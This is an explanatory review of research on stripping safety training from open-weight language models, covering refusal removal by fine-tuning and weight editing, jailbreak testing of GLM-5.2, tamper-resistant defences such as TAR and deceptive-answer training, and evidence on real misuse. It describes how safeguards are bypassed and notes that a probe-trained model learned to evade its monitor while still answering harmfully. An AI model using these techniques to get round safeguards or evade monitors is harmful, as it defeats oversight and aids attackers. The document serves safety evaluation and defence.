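Testers had to remove the model's refusals before they could measure its abilities. On one biology test, a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

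The retrained model was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and stayed below the expert baseline even though OpenAI had added training data for this task. The model beat o3 on only one of the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, by one point. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

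Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. On professional-level puzzles, the specialized version improved by less than the margin of error and scored three points below o3. No model completed an attack on a simulated computer network without hints.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching published code for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

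OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. The company also argued that the release would add little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The second argument depended partly on timing. SecureBio had found the retrained gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its own follow-up found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them, which strengthens OpenAI's case.

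Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new model only with existing ones could allow a series of releases to reach a dangerous level in small steps, none of which looks like a major advance. They therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

They also list reasons an attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small and contained no newly discovered real-world software flaws, and their models used simple tools. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The test also left out fraud, hate speech and other everyday misuse, where a much less capable model can do harm if it doesn't refuse.

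The result is no evidence that gpt-oss resisted retraining. OpenAI considered the release acceptable because the model, even without its refusals, was not capable enough to reach the High level. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may reach that level if progress continues. Safe releases would then probably need new methods, they write, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

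### Outside review of the test

OpenAI asked METR (an organization that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR published its own account (2025), which is useful mainly for its description of the limits of both the test and the review.

METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

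METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI improved a biology test that had overestimated performance, added training data similar to that test, and reported more about refusals. METR considers five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides this holistically, and later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can examine the scores but can't check how OpenAI got from them to its conclusion.

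One test could have decided the outcome. The older o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures that OpenAI had to correct. Without a published rule, it is unclear what would have happened if gpt-oss had passed ProtocolQA too.

METR also describes a route to misuse that its review did not cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and an attacker with little money could then build on that version. The attacker's budget would understate the resources used to make the final model.

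### Tampering as a test of other safeguards

OpenAI retrained one model to estimate the harm from one release. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used modification more generally, to find out how much capability a safeguard removes and how much it hides.

One research team studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose its knowledge of a subject. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and saved the model at eight points during each run. With one model published by other researchers, this made 65 models. They attacked each one in five ways that changed only the prompt and six that changed its weights or internal activations.

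The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and four of the methods. Guessing gives about 25%. The last column is a separate score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of ordinary written answers.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Answer quality before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
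| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting looked almost perfect in the prompt tests because accuracy rose by only two points. But after tampering, the model answered nearly as many questions correctly as the original model.

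Fine-tuning quickly restored the knowledge, with every attack using at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. A single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some attacks trained on biology papers, so the models may have learned a little from them. But one update is far too little to teach a model the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

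TAR resisted much better, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text. The researchers account for this with a score that subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

*S* = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

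A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. TAR lowered biology accuracy by 0.42 and general ability, measured as a weighted average of three tests, by 0.38, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.09. A model that has lost most of its abilities is hard to misuse, but it is also of little use for other purposes. Representation rerouting scored 0.96.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

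Che and colleagues also tested whether developers could use tampering to anticipate future prompt attacks. They used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones and compared the results with those of tampering. Their findings therefore apply to laboratory attacks, not to incidents after a release.

For 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. In a stricter check, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a prompt attack that they kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

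A developer can use fine-tuning tests even on a closed model whose weights will never be public, because they usually give a more cautious estimate of the worst case than prompts do. Che and colleagues compare this approach to designing a building to hold several times its expected load.

Tampering was less useful for predicting exactly how well a prompt attack would work. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83. A second experiment tested refusals instead of unlearning, using nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but there were too few models to show a reliable correlation between the two.

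All 65 models were variations on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the figure of 64 out of 65 is weak evidence about other model families.

### How a government evaluator tested GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated the published weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model.

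CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the model's safeguards with prompts. It wrote 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks and sent each one plainly and with the most effective of 30 public methods for getting around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the US models.

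GLM-5.2 behaved differently when the work looked like an ordinary technical task. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused.

CAISI reports that it did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This omission probably matters little for the attack-building tasks, because the model already complied with them. Its score on the full benchmark, 21.4% compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is therefore a reasonable first estimate of what it can do without special training. The biology results are harder to interpret, because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

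The comparison with US models also does not show which developer's safety training is better, because CAISI tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched on, as the public would use them, and tested GLM-5.2 from its weights alone. It is still a fair comparison of what users encounter.

Testing a modified version would have been affordable, judging by the $4,400 Anthropic later spent editing GLM-5.3. CAISI already had the weights and servers.

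### What a claim of durability means

The tests so far mostly measured what a model could do after its safeguards had failed. Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive modification. *TamperBench* (2026), a common framework for testing them, reports that researchers have proposed dozens in the past several years.

Whether a safeguard survives depends on the attack budget, meaning everything an attacker can use: examples, weight updates, computing time, repeated attempts, specialist data and knowledge of the defence. If *A*(*B*) is the set of all attacks possible with budget *B*, the worst outcome is:

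*H*(*B*) = the highest harmfulness rate after any attack in *A*(*B*)

A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so *H* can't fall as the budget grows. Testers try only some of the attacks in *A*(*B*), so the worst result they find may be lower than *H*(*B*). If a model withstands 100 harmful examples, that is evidence about attackers with 100 examples, but the model may still fail against 1,000 examples or against a different attack within the same budget.

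Repeated attempts show how much the budget can matter. Suppose a defence stops an attack 98% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 96 attempts succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.98^96 ≈ 0.86

A defence that stops only attackers with limited budgets can still be worthwhile. If removing a model's safeguards cost $1 million instead of $1, most people could no longer afford it. But the developer has to state how large a budget the defence is meant to withstand, and that amount should match the budgets of the attackers the developer is worried about.

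### Tamper-resistant training

TAR is one of the methods that simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks have little effect. Its good result in Che and colleagues' experiments was against nine fine-tuning attacks, each using at most 128 examples.

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them had worked on the earlier fine-tuning experiments. According to Young's summary, they found that researchers can easily overstate durability, because small changes to an attack can reverse the result. A defence may work only against the attacks its developers simulated, and an attacker has no reason to use the same ones.

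Changing the type of attack can have an even larger effect. Young cites a test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to resist fine-tuning. Instead of fine-tuning them, the attacker edited their weights and kept the best of 96 edits. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on a model without a defence.

Defences against editing have a similar problem. One plants a decoy in the model's activations, so that an attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds and removes the wrong one. According to Young, it reduced the success rate of an automated editing tool on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. *Fool's Gold* reports that the rate rose to 65% when the attacker adapted the search to the defence. The attacker in the second test knew how the defence worked, as a real attacker probably would if the defence's developers had published a paper about it.

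### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Unlearning can leave knowledge in the weights, which fine-tuning can then bring back, but an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the missing material, which means finding the documents and paying for more training. A claim about how well filtering resists tampering should therefore include how much dangerous text the attacker can train on.

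OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To check the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology.

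This is a weak test of filtering, because half of the dataset remains and a model may need to read about a subject only a few times to learn it. Despite their seven-figure budget, Wallace and colleagues also did not try the most obvious attack on this safeguard, which is to train gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had removed. They list this as one way an attacker might do better.

A model with a web browser may not need the knowledge in its weights, because it can look up what it has not learned. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version came from removing refusals and from the browser.

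Filtering training data also does little against harmful requests that need no specialist knowledge. Producing a fraudulent email or a hateful post takes only general writing ability, and no developer could remove the text that teaches a model to write. For these requests, refusals remain the main protection in the weights.

### Training on internal signals

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for the text it produces, and mainly affects the opening of an answer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) instead used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect harmful content. The researchers took a Llama 3 8B model that did not refuse requests and trained it until the probe no longer detected harmful content in its answers. They kept updating the probe during training because the model otherwise learned to avoid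 detection while still giving harmful answers.

The resulting model rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Other answers were placeholder text or broke down into nonsense. These answers are less useful than a clear refusal, but they contain no explicit refusal for an attacker to remove.

The table shows how two kinds of tampering affected the best version and the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure the harmfulness of answers to 40 requests. The two tests used different versions of the automatic judge, so the starting scores differ slightly.

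| Attack and budget | Probe-trained model | Ordinary Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight editing, best of 200 tries | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.09 to 0.83 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, 20% of them harmful | 0.09 to 0.66 | 0.11 to 0.86 |

The second test reversed the first test's ranking of the two models. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations removed almost all of the probe-trained model's safety and left the ordinary model nearly unchanged. A company could therefore remove the safeguard by accident if it fine-tuned the probe-trained model on customer service records. The first test alone would have been good evidence that the safeguard was durable.

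The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new safety training was a small addition to a model that had already lost its refusals, and that further training overwrote it. If so, the method might last longer on a model that still has its original safety training.

### False answers after the refusals are gone

*Fool's Gold*, published by a Microsoft researcher in August 2026, describes a defence meant to work even after a model's refusals are removed. The model refuses dangerous requests in normal use. If someone edits the weights to remove the refusals, it answers those requests fluently but with at least one critical mistake, such as a wrong quantity or temperature, so the attacker can't tell which answers to trust.

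To create this behaviour, the developer simulates the edit during training, rewarding false answers to dangerous requests while the simulated edit is active and preserving the original refusals and ordinary answers when it is inactive. A test with a harmless marker phrase showed that a model can learn to tell the two states apart. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before an edit and in 99.98% afterwards.

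The defence met the study's criteria on seven of eight models. After an edit, an automatic judge found a mistake that would make the procedure fail in 51% to 90% of these models' answers to dangerous chemistry and biology requests. The share was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in edited models without the defence. On the eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, it was 20%.

The study also tested attacks that did more than edit the weights. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, one of the models on which the defence worked best. The last column gives the share of critical details that the model stated correctly.

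| State of the model after the edit | Answers with a fatal mistake | Correct critical details |
|---|---|---|
| With the defence, no further training | 83% | 16% |
| With the defence, 300 updates on harmless data | 60% | 16% |
| With the defence, 3,000 updates on harmless data | 42% | 16% |
| With the defence, trained on 100 dangerous answers from another model | 30% | 38% |
| Without the defence, no further training | 20% | about 52% |

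Training on harmless data reduced the number of fatal mistakes by making the answers vaguer, but it did not restore correct information. Training on another model's unchecked answers restored some of it, but no longer helped when the researcher deliberately added mistakes to those answers. The defence therefore works best against attackers who have no other source of dangerous information, and *Fool's Gold* limits its main claim to this case.

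An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the details that recur. Combining 64 answers per question produced a completely correct procedure for 8% of questions on Qwen3-14B, 25% on Gemma 4 31B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure is based on only 24 questions. About half of the single answers from Qwen3.5-27B contained a fatal mistake, but an attacker could get around this most of the time by asking repeatedly.

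The defence has no effect on someone who gets past the refusals with a clever prompt, because prompting does not change the weights. It also fails if an undefended version of the same model is public, because an attacker can use that one. It therefore cannot protect most existing open-weight models, but it can still be applied to new releases.

False answers can be dangerous, because a wrong temperature can cause an accident as well as a failure. The judge found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download a modified copy for legitimate work could also get confident false answers without knowing that the original developer had trained the model to give them. *Fool's Gold* therefore calls for developers to disclose the defence.

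## Evidence on what the modified models change in the world

Experiments on fine-tuning and weight editing provide strong evidence that models attempt more harmful requests after their safety training is removed. There is less evidence about how well they carry out those requests, and they may do so poorly. There is very little evidence about how much harm results. Even if a modified model gives competent help, an attacker might have got the same help from a search engine, a hosted chatbot or an unmodified open-weight model.

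### Refusal and competence

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and competence in the same models. They gave three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code and sorting vulnerability reports, and ten requests for help with misuse. They suppressed the refusal direction while the models were running, without changing the weights.

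The models answered 47% of misuse requests, up from 10% (about 14 in 30, up from 3). Their average score on the security tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The table compares these results with those of other changes the researchers made.

| Change to the models | Security tasks refused | Security score | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.46 | 10% |
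| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 9% | 0.51 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless general instructions | 14% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 13% |

Removing refusals could raise the security score only slightly. The original models refused 17% of the legitimate tasks, and removing the refusal direction lowered this to 11%. Even if the models had scored zero on every refused task and then solved each newly attempted one perfectly, the average would have risen by only 0.06. They lost most of their points on tasks they attempted and did badly, which removing refusals can't fix.

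Removing a random direction reduced refusals of legitimate tasks as much as removing the refusal direction did, so the researchers can't attribute that improvement to the refusal direction. The jump in misuse answers did depend on removing the refusal direction, since removing a random one didn't cause it.

Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work nearly doubled the score, as one would expect if the models lacked skill more than willingness. The new score probably overstates the fine-tuned models' ability, because the training examples covered the same kinds of task as the test and automatic rules scored the answers. Isaac and Gervais also ran the repaired code for four tasks. The original models and those without the refusal direction passed one of the four, and the fine-tuned ones passed two.

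Three small models and ten misuse requests are a narrow basis for a general claim. The scoring also counted an answer as unsafe if it contained step-by-step language, whether or not the steps would have worked. Refusals may hide what a larger model can do, as they did for gpt-oss on long biology questions before it was retrained, and removing the safety training can then make a big difference to what the user gets. The study is still a good reason not to treat a compliance rate as a measure of ability.

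### How far open models trail closed ones

What someone gains by removing a model's refusals depends on how capable the model already is. In cybersecurity, several groups have estimated the capability of open-weight models by finding the older closed model that each one matches and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert with ten years' experience, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

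| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed models as a group | 6–7 months |

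*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives the last estimate. It covers a newer model than the other estimates but gives a longer gap than most of them. Epoch AI uses its own index, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the gap is steadily shrinking. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

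One of UK AISI's test ranges simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

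In a separate test of writing attacks on the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target. The leading closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. The security research firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

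These were laboratory results. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers built in a route to the target. On the other hand, AISI did little to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The gap gives defenders time to prepare before a similar model is available without outer safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A comparable open-weight model would arrive in August 2026 if the gap is four months, or in February 2027 if it is ten. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A shorter gap leaves organizations less time to install the repairs before anyone can download a similar model and remove its refusals.

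Price also matters to an attacker who can afford to fail many times. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far in each attempt.

But a smaller gap makes publishing weights more consequential in itself, and it is less clear how much removing the refusals adds in cybersecurity. The standard GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work either, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2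 also never refused offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

The requests that models still refuse are mostly openly malicious. Removing safety training therefore helps attackers who want to state their goal plainly, or who want an agent to work unsupervised without stopping to raise ethical objections. It helps less when the request already looks like routine security work.

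### Trials with people

Cyber tests can run without a person, but a biological attack would require someone to do physical work. Trials with people are therefore the most direct evidence of whether a model's help matters in a biological attack. Only one well-known trial of this kind used a model whose refusals had been removed.

*Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants played someone trying to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. They entered openly malicious questions into two versions of Llama 2 70B, one with its safety training and one that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove it. The original usually refused, but the modified version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. The researchers concluded that publishing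 the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were.

The experiment showed that removing refusals changed what the model would tell people. It had no group that used only the internet, so it could not show whether people learned more from the model than they could have found with a search engine. Scientists had published the virus's genome and described its reconstruction in 2005, so at least some of the material was already public. A model could still help by gathering scattered facts and explaining them to a beginner, but measuring that help requires comparison with an internet-only group. Knowing how one might obtain a virus also falls far short of being able to produce it.

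A larger trial addressed both problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. The participants did real laboratory tasks that imitate steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

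So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With about 76 people in each group, the result is compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by around 9 percentage points or raising it by around 6, enough to nearly double it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

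The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show what removing refusals adds, because the researchers did not compare an original model with a modified copy. A modified copy might have helped more if the models held back on some questions, but removal would have made no difference to these tasks if they answered everything. The results also may not apply to the models of late 2026, or to people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one difficult step.

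### The marginal-risk argument

The demand for a comparison with internet access alone is part of a broader argument about open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology. For each threat, analysts would estimate the existing risk and defences, look for evidence that open models increase the risk, ask how easily society could defend against the increase, and state their assumptions.

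In its simplest form, the quantity is a difference:

Added harm = harm with the modified copy available − harm with only the alternatives available

The measured effect of a modified model depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 10 succeed using search engines and hosted chatbots, 13 succeed using an open-weight model that still has its refusals, and 15 succeed using a modified copy with the refusals removed. Removing the refusals adds two successful attacks, while publishing the weights and removing the refusals together add five. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights should consider all five, but comparing the modified copy with the original measures only two.

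Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that the research on cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. The criticism was fair, because most experiments on removing safety training report how often a model complies, and even a rise from 0% to 100% doesn't show whether the answers gave anyone a new ability. A model that writes a phishing email adds little if criminals already have good templates and email filters catch the emails from either source.

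Kapoor and colleagues found a stronger case for added harm in sexual images of real people made without their consent, where open image models had made abuse easier. For other harms, a lack of evidence about marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small. The models available at the time of their review also could not attack a simulated company network on their own. The cyber results of 2026 make it harder to assume that older tools are an adequate substitute, although attackers who can get around the safeguards on closed models could still use those instead.

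The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, took a similar position in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restricting such models, but declined to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on risks and benefits, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

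People who defend open weights can reasonably cite this conclusion, because the NTIA considered that users can remove safeguards and still saw too little evidence for restrictions. But the agency was judging the evidence in 2024, and it expected its answer to change if the models did. AISI and CAISI's tests, which are the kind of monitoring it asked for, show a substantial increase in cyber ability since then. That is a reason to reconsider restrictions, but measuring ability alone isn't enough to determine whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

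### Reports of attackers using open models

Unlike the laboratory studies, official reports from late 2026 describe real attacks. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to automated hacking software, originally designed for security testing, that they combine with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

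This is direct evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show whether they use copies with refusals removed. The phrase "cheap, capable open models" also covers the original models, many of which comply with requests for technical help with attacks anyway. The NCSC's other explanation, resold access, involves hosted models whose weights the attackers can't edit.

The agency also emphasized that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the marginal-risk argument if the question is whether attackers gained new abilities. But the amount of harm could still increase, because a criminal who can try a known attack on a thousand companies instead of ten will probably find more victims.

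Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's warning about a coming surge, but also that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since attackers may use AI more often without the total number of successful attacks growing as quickly.

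Attackers also use ordinary commercial tools. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco's security group Talos, analysed records of what attackers had typed into AI programs on their own machines. These programs included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which rely on models in the cloud. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covered misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' tools. Someone who wants AI help with a crime doesn't necessarily need a modified model, which weakens any claim that removing refusals is the main route to misuse.

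Modified copies rarely appear in such reports, but this is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. A provider can search its logs for misuse, but nobody keeps a central record of how downloaded models are used. An investigator who finds a phishing email or malware usually can't tell which model wrote it, let alone whether someone had edited the weights. Even with a seized computer, the investigator would have to find the model files and compare them with the published originals. Misuse of hosted models is therefore more likely to appear in the statistics, and the share of attacks that involve modified copies is unknown.

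### Defensive uses

Refusals can also hinder people trying to prevent harm. The best-documented case followed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an attacker using an autonomous AI agent gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how refusals hindered the company when it asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs.

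The commercial models' safeguards blocked requests to analyse the logs, which contained the attacker's real commands and attack code. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run inside its own network, so that none of the sensitive data left the company. Axios reports that the breach involved OpenAI's closed models.

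The safeguards that hindered the work belonged to hosted services, and the standard GLM-5.2 was permissive enough for the job. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for the usefulness of open weights than for the usefulness of removing refusals.

Open weights have other legitimate uses that don't depend on removing refusals. AISI points out that organizations can adapt a model to a specific task and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including work by AISI staff, also requires the weights. Anthropic, which criticized the release of GLM-5.3, accepted that the model's abilities could also help people secure their systems.

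Defenders will sometimes need a model that refuses less than the published version. In Isaac and Gervais's experiment, fine-tuning on security work ended refusals of legitimate tasks with little increase in compliance with misuse requests. If that result holds for larger models, a security team would be better off fine-tuning a model for its own work than downloading a general-purpose copy that refuses nothing.

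Providers of closed models could meet part of the demand by verifying defenders and relaxing the filters for them. This would not have fully solved Hugging Face's problem, because the company would still have had to send its attack logs to an outside provider during an emergency.
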